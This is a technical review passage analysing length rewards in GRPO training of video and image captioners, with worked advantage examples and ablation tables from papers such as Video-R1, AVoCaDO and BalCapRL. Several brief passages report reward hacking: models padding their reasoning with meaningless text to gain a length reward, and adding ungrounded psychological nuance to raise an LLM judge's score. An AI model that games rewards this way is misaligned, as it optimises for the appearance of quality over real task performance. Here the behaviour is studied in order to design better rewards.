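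### A video captioner whose length settled

In *VideoCap-R1*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the video model Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,500 videos with no length term in the reward and saw no runaway growth in output length. The model first writes a plan that lists the people or objects in the video with their attributes and actions, and then writes the caption. The reward is the sum of a score for following this format, a plan score and an event score.

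The plan score is based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so listing actions that match nothing in the reference lowers it. The event score depends on the share of the reference's events that the caption conveys. It is 0 below one threshold, 0.5 between that threshold and a higher one, and 1 from the higher threshold up, where describing more events does not raise the score.

During training, response length fell, rose and then settled, with slight fluctuations. Meng and colleagues attribute the initial fall to the model replacing its original way of reasoning with the new one, and the later fluctuations to its adapting to videos that contain different amounts of information. They tested neither explanation. Their curve also plots only the length of the entire response, so it can't show whether the caption grew while the plan shrank, or the reverse.

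On the video benchmark DREAM-1K, the captions' coverage of the reference events rose from 26.8% to 34.7%, while precision stayed at 33.6%. The F1 plan score and the cap on the event score may have limited the captions' length. The researchers trained one model without the plan score and one without the caption score, but they report only benchmark results for these, not lengths.

Meng and colleagues also tried a different caption score, in which a language model rated completeness and naturalness from 0 to 10. The captioner learned to add psychological nuance that raised the score but had little to do with what the video showed. Scoring by a language model can therefore distort the content of descriptions as well as their length.

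### What GRPO itself contributes

The training algorithm can also affect output length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing each rollout's loss by its length softens the penalty on long bad rollouts. Among good rollouts, the division favours short ones because it concentrates the encouragement on fewer tokens. The effect would therefore occur only with losses that include this division, and would lengthen only rollouts that score below their group's mean, which in mathematics are the wrong answers. With graded scores for descriptions, nearly every group contains some below-average rollouts, so the effect could operate almost all the time. However, the loss that Meng and colleagues give for VideoCap-R1 includes the division, and the length of their responses still settled.

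Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, analyse a version of GRPO that averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so that every token counts equally. A finished rollout of L tokens contains L − 1 tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. If the rollout's advantage is A, training pushes the probability of each of these tokens in proportion to A. The net push towards continuing is then

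A(L − 1) − A = A(L − 2)

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the −2A terms cancel when one sums over all N rollouts:

net push towards length = A₁L₁ + A₂L₂ + … + A_N L_N

If every reward is either 0 or 1, with standard deviation σ, this sum equals

N · σ · (mean length of correct rollouts − mean length of wrong rollouts)

GRPO then lengthens outputs only when the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones, and shortens them when the correct ones are shorter.

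A group of four rollouts shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose two correct answers have 500 tokens each and an advantage of 1, while two wrong answers have 100 and 900 tokens and an advantage of −1. If every token counts equally, the net push is 500 + 500 − 100 − 900 = 0. If the loss divides by each rollout's length, each token in the short wrong answer receives nine times the penalty of a token in the long one, and counting continuing and ending tokens in the same way gives a small net push towards length. If the correct answers had 100 and 900 tokens and the wrong ones 500 each, dividing by length would push towards brevity.

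The result of Han and colleagues requires rewards of 0 or 1, a single advantage for the whole rollout, and outputs that end before the token limit. It also simplifies by counting all tokens equally, although only those at points where the model might have stopped directly affect length.

The restriction to rewards of 0 or 1 is easy to relax. For graded rewards, the sum of advantages times lengths equals

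N · (correlation of reward and length within the group) · (standard deviation of length)

A checklist reward therefore pushes answers to get longer whenever the longer answers to the same prompt tend to satisfy more of the list. The checklist study would need to measure this correlation among answers to the same prompt, but its published correlation compares answers from different points in training.

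Han and colleagues conclude from their analysis that a model cannot hack GRPO through length, because longer outputs gain only if they are more often correct. That holds for an exact check of a mathematical answer. But in the how-to experiment, an output counted as correct if the judge found no failure, and rewording a procedure at greater length could be enough to pass.

Outputs that reach the token limit need separate treatment. A mathematical solution that runs out of tokens usually has no final answer and gets no reward, which discourages excessive length. A coverage reward would not discourage it in the same way, because a description cut off at the limit may already include most of the reference facts.

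Giving different parts of a rollout different advantages can also change output length and accuracy. Han and colleagues have a stronger model find the first mistake in each wrong solution, then treat the text before it more leniently than the text after it. A setting λ controls how much positive credit the correct opening receives. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the average solution length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered mean accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. The researchers attribute this to the model prolonging the safe part of a solution before attempting the difficult steps. A reward that credits each correct sentence of a description separately could similarly encourage a model to describe obvious details at length.

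## A fixed length window: Video-R1 and its successors

One way to keep outputs from becoming too long or too short is to add a bonus for any length between two constants. An early example is *Video-R1*, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers questions about videos. Its window was meant for questions with short answers that a rule can mark right or wrong. The same window can discourage better captions when it is applied to long descriptions.

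### A bonus for correct answers

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned it on 165,000 worked solutions, and then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on image and video questions. Most of the questions are multiple choice or have a numerical answer. If R is the reward before the length bonus, the final reward is

R + 0.2, if the answer is correct and the response has 320 to 512 tokens

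R, otherwise

The aim was to encourage deeper reasoning without overthinking. Training also cut responses off at 768 tokens, so they could not run far past the window.

The bonus never raises a wrong answer's reward above a correct one's. If four of eight answers are correct and two of those are inside the window, the rewards, ignoring their other parts, are 1.2, 1.2, 1, 1 and four zeros. The advantages are 1.17 for the correct answers inside the window, 0.81 for the correct answers outside it and −0.99 for the wrong ones, so training still reinforces every correct answer. But if all eight answers are correct and four are inside the window, the advantages are 1 for those inside and −1 for those outside, so training discourages half of the correct answers purely because of their length.

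### Training without the bonus

In an appendix, the researchers compared this model with one trained without the length bonus. Responses became clearly shorter during training without the bonus, but grew and settled at a higher level with it. The model trained without the bonus also scored lower on average across the benchmarks. The paper charts both results but gives no numbers in the text. For scale, the whole reinforcement learning stage raised the mean of the six benchmark scores by 3.2 points, from 53.7 to 56.9, with 16 frames per video.

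The researchers' explanation, which they call a guess, is that without the bonus the model tends to reason less deeply and give shorter, possibly less informative responses, which generalise less well. The comparison cannot confirm this because it measured length and accuracy, not the depth of the reasoning. Responses became shorter without the bonus, so the comparison mainly tested the lower limit of 320 tokens and provides little evidence about the upper limit.

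*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found the same drift in a later experiment on audio questions. Under plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing. The full method adds a rubric-based reward for the reasoning and a length penalty, and with both, lengths stayed stable. When the researchers removed only the penalty, responses grew without limit.

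Whether the lower or upper limit of a length window matters more therefore depends on the other rewards. In both experiments, a reward for the final answer let the reasoning get shorter, so a lower limit was useful. A coverage reward usually makes outputs longer, so the upper limit is likely to matter more for captions.

### Whether the longer reasoning helped

*VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the trained model, once with its usual reasoning and once with an instruction to answer without explanation. For comparison, it also tested the original Qwen2.5-VL with direct answers. All three tests allowed up to 256 frames per video. The table shows the average response length in tokens and the benchmark scores. The last benchmark, Charades-STA, measures how well a model locates a moment in a video.

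| | Tokens | VideoMME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, reasoning | 386 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained model, direct answer | 17.6 | 64.6 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| Original model, direct answer | 10.2 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 52.9 |

The average reasoning response is well inside the window and about 22 times as long as a direct answer. Yet reasoning improved the score on only one of the five benchmarks, by one point, and the original model scored at least slightly higher on all five. Across the three reasoning models that Liu, Zhuge and colleagues tested, reasoning helped mostly on mathematics and physics questions. On simpler questions, the reasoning often described the video again and led to the same answer.

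These results weaken the guess about deep reasoning but do not refute it. Long reasoning during training could still improve a model that later answers directly. Nobody has run the same test on the model trained without the bonus.

Some of the length is also filler. In one example in *Video-R1*, the model settles on option C, confirms it "one last time", gives its final answer and then verifies it "one last time" again. The prompt may contribute to this, since it includes instructions to think like a person pondering deeply and to use expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm".

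Other evidence suggests that a moderate length helps, but it doesn't support these particular limits. *EgoExo-Con* (2025), which concerns the timing of events filmed from different viewpoints, compared training with reasoning of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. At 128 tokens, accuracy was low and training was unstable. At 512, the reasoning earned high rewards but accuracy was often lower. The researchers chose 256 tokens, which would earn no bonus under a window that starts at 320.

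### Copied and resized windows

*VidGuard-R1*, the detector of AI-generated video, kept the same limits and halved the bonus to 0.1. In the mixed group of eight above, this would narrow the gap between correct answers inside and outside the window from 0.36 to 0.19. It would change nothing in the group where all eight answers are correct, because the size of the bonus cancels out.

The explanation matters more in this task, since a user may want to know why the model classified a video as fake. GPT-4.1 mini rated the explanations at about 8 out of 10 after GRPO training, up from under 6 for the original model. But the ablations varied other parts of the reward and kept the length bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

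Other tasks need quite different limits. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) trains an assistant that watches live first-person video and replies when a reply would be useful. Its length window for these replies runs from 26 to 37. *Video-R1* acknowledges that its own window ignores the complexity of each question and suggests adapting the window. *CARE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed preference also becomes unsuitable as the model improves.

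### A reward that rises with length

*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* shows what can happen when a length reward has no condition on correctness. The researchers trained a small video model, with a language component of three billion parameters, on 5,496 multiple-choice questions about clips of up to 30 seconds. With rewards only for format and correctness, responses did not grow and even shortened slightly. The researchers then added a length reward of

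0.5 · min(1, Len / ML)

where Len is the length of the reasoning and ML is the length at which the reward reaches its maximum. Responses became much longer, but the model padded them with meaningless reasoning. Performance did not improve, and training took much longer.

Padding raised the total reward because the separate rewards were added together, as is usual. An answer in the right format received 0.5 for format and up to 0.5 for length, and a correct one received another 1. Making a wrong answer longer could therefore double its reward. The researchers changed the rule so that a wrong answer loses the format and length rewards it would have received.

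| Answer | Simple sum, no reasoning | Simple sum, full length | With penalty, no reasoning | With penalty, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the penalty in place, responses kept growing and the researchers saw better reasoning. They give no benchmark scores for the version without the penalty, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

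The new rule also has a side effect on hard questions. Suppose that a share p of the rollouts for a question is correct and that length has no influence on correctness. Extra length raises the reward of the correct rollouts and lowers that of the wrong ones at the same rate, so the average effect is proportional to

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever the model gets the question wrong more than half the time. Training then favours shorter reasoning on the questions where more thought might help, unless longer reasoning raises accuracy enough to compensate. The bonus in *Video-R1* avoids this problem because a wrong answer gets the same reward at any length.

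*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* also tested removing the KL penalty from GRPO, followed by two normalisation steps, the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation. Benchmark performance improved at each stage. Without the normalisation steps, responses became noticeably shorter and the model tended to describe the video without analysing the answer options, so the higher scores evidently did not require long reasoning.

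### The same window applied to long captions

For captions, the *Video-R1* length bonus needs a quality threshold instead of a correct answer. The paper scores free-form answers by their word overlap with a reference and, for a different bonus, suggests counting answers as correct above a threshold such as 0.5. The same threshold would work for the length bonus.

In a hypothetical example, four captions of the same video have 300, 450, 900 and 1,500 tokens, and their quality rises with length. A caption counts as correct if its quality is at least 0.5.

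| Tokens | Quality | Advantage without bonus | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | −1.26 | 0.4 | −1.67 |
| 450 | 0.5 | −0.63 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 900 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 1,500 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Only the 450-token caption gets the bonus. Training would otherwise discourage this caption because it is worse than average, but the bonus makes training encourage it exactly as much as the clearly better 900-token caption. In general, a caption inside the window gets a higher reward than any caption too long for the window whose quality score is less than 0.2 higher. This could not happen with right-or-wrong answers, because their scores differ by 1.

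Even with the bonus, the group's advantages still reward longer captions overall. If we multiply each advantage by its caption's length and add the results, as in the analysis by Han and colleagues, the total is about 1,800 without the bonus and 1,450 with it, so the bonus weakens the push towards longer captions by about a fifth.

The bonus can also reverse that push. Suppose that three captions have 400 tokens and a quality of 0.5, while a fourth has 700 tokens and a quality of 0.65. Without the bonus, the longer caption has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. With the bonus, the rewards are 0.7 for the short captions and 0.65 for the long one, which reverses the sign of every advantage. Training now discourages the best caption in the group, whose advantage is −1.73. A model that usually writes captions inside the window would therefore have trouble learning to write captions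 outside it.

A model whose captions are already longer than the window faces no such pressure. If the four captions have 700, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, none earns the bonus, so it has no effect. The same window can thus keep a model that writes short captions from writing longer ones, without restraining a model that already writes long ones. Copying the whole recipe would also cut off the three longest of these captions, because it limits output to 768 tokens.

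### How long the captions need to be

*LongCaptioning* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LongCaption-Bench, a test set of 281 videos averaging 1,060 seconds (nearly 18 minutes). Its reference captions average 1,161 words. At a rough rate of four tokens to three words, that is about 1,550 tokens, three times the window's upper limit of 512 tokens (about 384 words). Only 38 of the 281 references have fewer than 500 words, so at least 86% are too long for the window.

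Reference lengths are only a rough guide to what readers need. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted these captions, and people then corrected errors and filled in omissions, so some of the length may reflect the model's style. A video's duration does not determine the length of its caption either. Wei and colleagues also produced a training set whose captions average 1,198 words for videos of only 93 seconds. A designer has to know how much detail the reader wants before choosing length limits.

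The open models that Wei and colleagues tested rarely wrote more than about 300 words, even when the video grew from 1 minute to 20. That is roughly 400 tokens, close to the middle of the window. The bonus would therefore reward such models for writing captions of the length that the researchers wanted to exceed. Wei and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model on longer examples, and it then produced captions of more than 1,000 words.

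### A wide window in video captioning

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a model to write long captions with a narrow fixed window and compares it with the same model trained without one. The closest case is the captioner of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AVSCap*, which describes both the pictures and the sound of clips shorter than two and a half minutes. Its reward is the sum of three parts:

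- 1 if the caption's length is between 200 and 2,048, and 0 otherwise
- the share of the reference's speech that the caption preserves, from 0 to 1
- the share of the reference's linked sounds and sights that the caption conveys, from 0 to 1

Wang and colleagues chose the lower limit to rule out captions that omit most of the content. The upper limit discourages repetition and keeps the caption short enough to fit in the model's context window alongside the video. They call the length reward a "coarse validity constraint" and use the other two parts of the reward to judge quality. All four captions in the table above would earn the length bonus, so only quality would affect their ranking. But captions earn the bonus regardless of quality, and it is large enough that a caption outside the length limits loses as much as one that conveys none of the linked sounds and sights.

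The trained model scored 60.4% on the researchers' own benchmark, ahead of every other open model they tested and close to Gemini 3 Pro at 61.0%. These scores do not show whether the window helped, because the ablations compare different amounts of fine-tuning data and test reinforcement learning as a whole, without isolating the length reward. The benchmark also measures only coverage, so it does not penalize padding or false statements.

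## A fixed token ceiling: AVoCaDO and later video captioners

In *AVoCaDO*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe the pictures and sound of a video together. They added a length reward to save computation and to prevent repetition collapse, in which a caption starts repeating itself and often fails to stop. The reward uses the same 2,048-token limit as the later AVSCap, but as the start of a gradual penalty instead of a cut-off. Three later captioners copied the form of this reward.

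### The length formula

AVoCaDO starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in video and sound. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 107,000 captions that Gemini-2.5-Pro had written, then ran GRPO on 2,000 of the same examples with eight rollouts per video. The reward is the unweighted sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- The checklist score is the share of the reference caption's key points that the new caption mentions, as judged by GPT-4.1. Key points cover actions, sounds, camera work, static details and the links between sound and picture.
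- The dialogue score is an F1 score for quoted speech. It depends on how closely the quoted lines match the reference and on whether the caption attributes them to the right speakers.
- The length score depends only on the number of tokens, L.

The length score is

1, if L < 2,048

1 − (L − 2,048) / 2,048, if 2,048 ≤ L < 4,096

0, otherwise

The table applies this formula to four captions of one video. The checklist scores are hypothetical, and the example assumes equal dialogue scores, which cancel out.

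| Tokens | Checklist score | Length score | Advantage without length score | Advantage with length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1 | 1 | −1.57 | −0.20 |
| 1,200 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| 3,072 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| 4,500 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | −1.53 |

The 4,500-token caption covers no more than the 1,200-token one, so a coverage reward alone would score them equally. With the length score, training strongly discourages the longer caption.

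Chen and colleagues write that the length reward should "encourage complete captions while penalizing excessive length". The formula does favour complete captions if "complete" means finished before the token limit. It doesn't reward a short caption for covering more of the video, because captions of 150 and 1,200 tokens both score 1. In this group, it even weakens the training signal against the 150-token caption, whose advantage rises from −1.57 to −0.20 because the overlong captions lower the group's average reward. Only the checklist and dialogue scores can encourage fuller captions.

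The formula also treats justified and unjustified length alike. The 3,072-token caption covers the most key points but falls from first place to second. A caption of the same length that kept repeating one paragraph would lose the same 0.5, although its checklist score would presumably be lower.

Beyond 2,048 tokens, each extra token lowers the reward by 1/2,048. If the checklist has n key points, mentioning one more adds 1/n. If nothing else changes, the extra text therefore raises the total reward only if it takes fewer than 2,048/n tokens. That limit is about 51 tokens with 40 key points and about 26 with 80. A video with many scenes is likely to have a longer checklist, so each detail adds less to the reward while the penalty per token stays the same.

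### Where the thresholds came from

An appendix explains the two thresholds but does not compare them with alternatives. The upper one follows mainly from the model's context window, since the video frames, audio, prompt and caption must all fit in 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues limit the frames to 25,600 tokens, and the audio takes 25 tokens per second. A 100-second video can therefore use 28,100 tokens, and a 4,096-token caption would leave only 572 for the prompt, which is why they limited the training videos to 100 seconds.

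They also measured the captions that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote for videos of up to 100 seconds. The mean lengths were below 1,437 tokens, so a threshold of 2,048 leaves typical captions unpenalised. The longest captions rarely exceeded 3,982 tokens, just under the upper threshold. But a caption of 3,982 tokens would score only 0.06, so some of the captions used as a guide would themselves be penalised. These figures also reflect how much Gemini tends to write, which may differ from how much a reader needs.

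### What the length reward changed

Chen and colleagues tested the rewards by adding them one at a time and evaluating on two sets of videos. The video-SALMONN-2 test set has 483 clips of 30 to 60 seconds. Its error score is the percentage of missed events plus the percentage of hallucinated events. On Daily-Omni, Gemini-2.5-Pro answers questions about each video from the caption alone. The repetition columns give the share of captions with repetition collapse.

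| Rewards used in GRPO | video-SALMONN-2 errors | Repetition | Daily-Omni accuracy | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 41.4 | 3.5% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Dialogue | 41.3 | 2.4% | 49.5% | 6.0% |
| Dialogue and checklist | 37.3 | 3.9% | 49.5% | 4.9% |
| Dialogue, checklist and length | 37.3 | 0.4% | 50.1% | 1.0% |

Adding the length reward cut repetition collapse from 3.9% (about 19 captions) to 0.4% (2 captions) on the first set, and from 4.9% to 1.0% on Daily-Omni. This is good evidence that a ceiling can suppress runaway captions, although it comes from one training run per row.

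The other two rewards had no consistent effect on repetition. The rate was already 3.5% and 5.1% after fine-tuning, so most of the problem predated reinforcement learning. A checklist score cannot correct it because a caption that repeats a sentence still covers the same key points. The dialogue score penalises repeated quotations because they lower its precision, but it does not penalise repeated descriptions.

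As in the *ViRA* example, GRPO strongly penalises a lone outlier, which helps explain why such a simple term worked. If one of eight otherwise equal captions runs past 4,096 tokens while the others stay below 2,048, its advantage is −2.65. At a collapse rate of 4%, about 28% of groups would contain at least one such caption if collapses were independent, so this contrast would occur often in training.

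The evidence on caption quality is weaker. Chen and colleagues say the length reward also improved the other metrics, but the error score did not change. Accuracy on Daily-Omni rose by 0.6 points, or about seven of its 1,197 questions, which could easily be chance. The dialogue F1 score rose by 1.0 point on both sets. The safer conclusion is that the length reward did no visible harm to quality on these short videos. The comparison gives no caption lengths, so it can't show whether ordinary captions became shorter or only the runaway ones disappeared.

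### Later versions of the ceiling

| Captioner | Length score | Training clips | Separate test of the length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVoCaDO | 1 up to 2,048, falling to 0 at 4,096 | Up to 100 seconds | Yes, for repetition and quality |
| TimeChat-Captioner | Adopted from AVoCaDO | Mostly 50–60 seconds in the full training set | No |
| CapRL++ | 1 up to 2,048, falling to 0 at 3,072 | Mostly under 30 seconds | Yes, for length, truncation and quality |
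| AudioMap | 1 up to 2,048, falling to 0 at 3,072 | Mostly under 90 seconds | Yes, for quality only |
| AVSCap | 1 from 200 to 2,048, otherwise 0 | Typically within 90 seconds | No |

All five of these papers except CapRL++ have authors from the Kling team at the video company Kuaishou, so the spread of the design is weak evidence that separate groups found it to work.

*TimeChat-Captioner* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides a video into timestamped scenes and describes each under six headings, such as dialogue and camera work. It adopts the length reward to prevent endless repetition and hallucination in overlong outputs. The length reward has a weight of 0.5, while the timestamp and caption-quality rewards each have a weight of 1. The ablation removes only the caption-quality reward, so the length reward's contribution is unknown.

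The length term may overlap with another part of the reward, which gives the model 0.5 if a program can read the structured list of scenes it must write. An output that repeats itself until the token limit would normally leave the list unfinished and lose this reward too, so the format rule could discourage some of these outputs even without a length term.

CapRL++, the successor to CapRL, provides the clearest evidence about length. Xing and colleagues extended their question-answering reward from images to video. Image captions had grown under this reward without a length term. Without the ceiling, captions kept growing during training, and more than 30% of responses hit the token limit. With the ceiling, caption length stabilized, benchmark results were comparable, and generating rollouts was about 9% faster.

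The ceiling does not guarantee precise captions. On the DREAM-1K benchmark, scored against denser references than the originals, full CapRL++ training raised coverage from 33.4% to 45.4% but lowered precision from 89.4% to 82.3%. Xing and colleagues attribute the drop partly to mistakes in denser captions and partly to correct details missing from the references. A length score cannot distinguish mistakes from correct details, and adding either lowers the score only if the caption exceeds 2,048 tokens.

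*AudioMap* (Rong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thresholds to descriptions of sound. The main reward depends on whether a caption contains enough evidence to fill gaps in a set of statements. Each gap earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 if the caption lacks the information and −1 if it supports a wrong answer. A second reward checks the timing of events. The length score has a weight of 0.2, so an overlong caption loses at most a tenth of the main reward's range, whereas in AVoCaDO it can lose as much as a caption that mentions none of the key points.

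Adding the length score in AudioMap hardly changed the results. Accuracy on Omni-Cloze, a fill-in-the-gap test, stayed at 64.6%. Scores on two question-answering benchmarks went from 62.2 to 63.3 and from 72.5 to 72.4, and the timing score went from 57.3 to 57.4. Rong and colleagues say the term is meant to prevent overlong outputs and repetitive loops, but they don't report lengths or repetition rates in their ablation, so it tests for side effects but not for the intended effect.

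The length score falls faster in CapRL++ and AudioMap than in AVoCaDO. A caption of 2,560 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 0.75, and one of 3,072 scores 0 instead of 0.5. This creates larger score differences between captions just above 2,048 tokens. But if all the captions in a group exceed 3,072 tokens, their length scores are all zero and cancel out, whereas AVoCaDO's formula would still favour those below 4,096.

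AVSCap does not lower the reward gradually above its ceiling, so a caption of 2,049 tokens loses as much as one that never ends. The other designs give the 150-token caption in the example a score of 1, but AVSCap would give it 0 because it sets a floor of 200 tokens. The floor does not encourage detailed captions, since a caption of 201 tokens gets the full score. Wang and colleagues base the ceiling on their training conditions, which were clips typically no longer than about 90 seconds, one frame per second and a 32K context window.

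### Longer and denser videos

AVoCaDO's training met two conditions that favor a constant ceiling. The first is that the clips are short and their good captions all fall well below the ceiling. The exact threshold then matters little, because a caption stuck in a loop will exceed any reasonable limit. The second is that the context window is nearly full, so a caption that doesn't fit gets cut off however useful it is.

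Whether a caption exceeds the ceiling depends on its level of detail as well as the video's duration. The training captions of Yao and colleagues average 877 words, mostly for clips of 50 to 60 seconds. If a typical clip lasts 55 seconds and every three words make about four tokens, captions this dense would reach 2,048 tokens at about 96 seconds of video and 4,096, where AVoCaDO's length score is zero, at just over three minutes. The LongCaption-Bench references average only about 1,550 tokens for videos of nearly 18 minutes, so a caption of that length would receive the full length score.

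Raising the thresholds would not be enough for dense captions of longer videos. At AVoCaDO's settings, three minutes of sound take 4,500 tokens, which would leave fewer than 2,700 for the prompt and the caption together. The model would need a larger context window or a more compact representation of the video. Yao and colleagues currently avoid the problem by cutting long videos into clips of about a minute and captioning each clip separately. If the ceiling applies to each clip, the captions for a ten-minute video can total about ten times the ceiling, though they may introduce the same people or places repeatedly.

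Training on short clips can still help a captioner with long videos. After training mostly on clips under 30 seconds, CapRL++ wrote captions of 30-to-60-minute videos that supported more correct answers than the original model's. Xing and colleagues did not test whether a higher ceiling would have helped further. Longer captions might not fix poor performance on long videos. Wang and colleagues found that three open models did worse as videos lengthened from 30–50 seconds to more than 90, and they attribute the decline to difficulty in processing long inputs.

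A single ceiling is hardest to set for a mixture of short and long videos. At the density of Yao and colleagues' captions, a 15-second clip needs about 320 tokens, so a model could write more than six times that many before losing any reward. The same ceiling would penalise an equally dense description of a two-minute video. Raising it for the longer video would allow more padding in the shorter one.

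## Length measured against a reference caption: UGC-VideoCaptioner and BalCapRL

A length target based on a reference caption can adapt to each video or image. People and strong models usually write more about a busy scene than a still one, so the reference's length roughly indicates how much there is to describe. Researchers have used this length both as a minimum and as the centre of an acceptable range.

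### A minimum based on the teacher's caption

*UGC-VideoCaptioner* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) trained a small model to describe the pictures and sound of TikTok videos. It used distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The teacher, Gemini-2.5-Flash, captioned 20,000 videos. The student, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, first learned to imitate 1,000 of these captions and was then trained with GRPO on another 1,000.

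If ρ is the length of the student's caption divided by that of the teacher's, the length reward is

0, if ρ < 0.5

0.5, if 0.5 < ρ < 0.7

1, if ρ > 0.7

With a 600-word reference, a 250-word caption earns 0, a 350-word caption earns 0.5 and a 450-word caption earns 1. A 3,000-word caption also earns 1, although it is five times as long as the reference.

The stated aim was for the student to learn the teacher's distribution of lengths, but the formula only discourages captions that are too short. When every caption in a group exceeds 70% of the reference's length, the length rewards are equal and cancel out. A student that has already imitated the teacher may write captions that long from the start. If so, the length reward would rarely affect training.

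Only the other reward can discourage excess length. Gemini-2.5-Flash compares the caption with the reference and scores it from 1 to 5, considering the scene, characters and objects, sounds, on-screen text and theme of the video. A caption that clearly contradicts the reference can score no more than 2, so one invented detail could lower a long caption's score by three points. The scoring rules don't penalize repetition or padding. If the two rewards are simply added together, a very short caption loses only one point for its length, so a student that is unsure of the details may do better by leaving them out.

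The scores below average GPT-4o's ratings of how well the captions cover the sound, the pictures and the details.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.18 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples | 55.40 |
| Supervised training on 1,000 examples | 58.96 |
| Supervised training on 10,000 examples | 59.87 |
| Supervised training on 20,000 examples | 60.50 |
| Supervised training on 1,000, then reinforcement learning on 1,000 | 60.01 |

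Reinforcement learning raised the score of the model trained to imitate 1,000 captions by 1.05 points, slightly more than the 0.91 points gained from imitating another 9,000. However, Wu and colleagues did not test the length reward alone or report caption lengths for this comparison, so the whole gain could have come from the judge's score.

### A range that controls the language reward

In BalCapRL, an image-captioning method, Ye and colleagues discourage captions that are too short or too long, because coverage and precision rewards push length in opposite directions. The full reward combines precision and coverage with a language score, each between 0 and 1. Precision counts only assertions about things a person could point to, such as "a red door", which excludes phrases like "adds depth". The language score averages ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence, and the judge marks down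 repetition, overloaded sentences and captions that read like lists of facts.

GPT-5-mini wrote the reference captions for about 90,000 images, and GPT-4o-mini scored the model's captions in the main experiments.

Length affects only the language reward. If ρ is the ratio of the caption's length to the reference's, in tokens, the language reward is

the language score, if τₗ ≤ ρ ≤ τᵤ

0, otherwise

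The main experiments use τₗ = 0.5 and τᵤ = 2, so the range for a 600-token reference is 300 to 1,200 tokens. A 3,000-token caption keeps its precision and coverage rewards but loses its language reward, however well written it is. Ye and colleagues call this reward masking.

Unlike a length bonus, BalCapRL's mask gives a badly written caption nothing for being the right length. With the mask, good writing earns a reward only if the length is acceptable. This reverses the conditional design that Liu and colleagues recommend, which grants an easy reward, such as one for length, only if the output does well enough on a harder goal.

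Because BalCapRL normalises each reward separately, a lone caption outside the length range gets a strongly negative language advantage. It can also shrink the differences in advantage between well-written and poorly written captions among the others. Suppose eight captions have language scores of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The advantages of the best and worst differ by 3.6. If one of the captions that scored 0.8 falls outside the range, its reward drops to 0 and the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.27. The advantages of the best and worst of the other captions then differ by only 0.7, so the language reward mostly trains the model to keep captions within the range.

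Like a fixed window, the mask has no effect if every caption in the group is outside the range, so the model must already write some captions of acceptable length.

### The argument against a linear penalty

A simpler design would reduce the reward in proportion to the difference in length between the caption and the reference. Ye and colleagues argue that this limits exploration because it pulls the model towards the reference length early in training, before it has tried other lengths. They expect the problem to be worst when the reference is much longer or shorter than the model's original captions.

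The linear penalty that they tested is more lenient than this, since it also tolerates a range of lengths. It measures the distance outside the range as

d = max(ρ − τᵤ, 0) + max(τₗ − ρ, 0)

and subtracts it from the normalised advantage A:

A′ = A − λ · d

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The subtraction comes after normalisation, so a penalty that is the same for the whole group does not cancel. If all eight captions are equally far outside the range, training discourages all of them, whereas the mask would do nothing. This fits the argument about early pressure. But the penalty is zero everywhere inside the range, so it does not pull captions towards the exact length of the reference.

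Caption lengths don't seem to have converged on the reference length either. The model trained with the linear penalty wrote captions that averaged 90 in length, compared with 131 for the untrained model. The references were probably longer than 90, because training with a mask with an upper limit of 1 produced captions that averaged 121.

A more likely explanation is that the penalty was too weak against short captions. With a range of 0.5 to 2, a caption at 0.45 times the reference length has a d of only 0.05, and even an empty caption has a d of 0.5. A caption five times the reference length has a d of 3. The mask removes the entire language reward for a caption at 0.45 times. The experiment therefore supports the mask over this penalty but does not show that linear penalties fail because they restrict exploration.

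### How the limits affected captions

The table orders the Qwen2.5-VL-3B results by average caption length. The benchmarks cover correctness and completeness (DCScore), question answering (CaptionQA) and preference (CapArena).

| Length control | Average length | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, 0 to 3 | 80 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 |
| None | 81 | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 |
| Linear penalty | 90 | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 |
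| Mask, 0.5 to 1 | 121 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 |
| Untrained model | 131 | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Mask, 0.5 to 2 | 203 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
| Mask, 0.5 to 6 | 280 | 54.5 | 75.8 | −36.7 |
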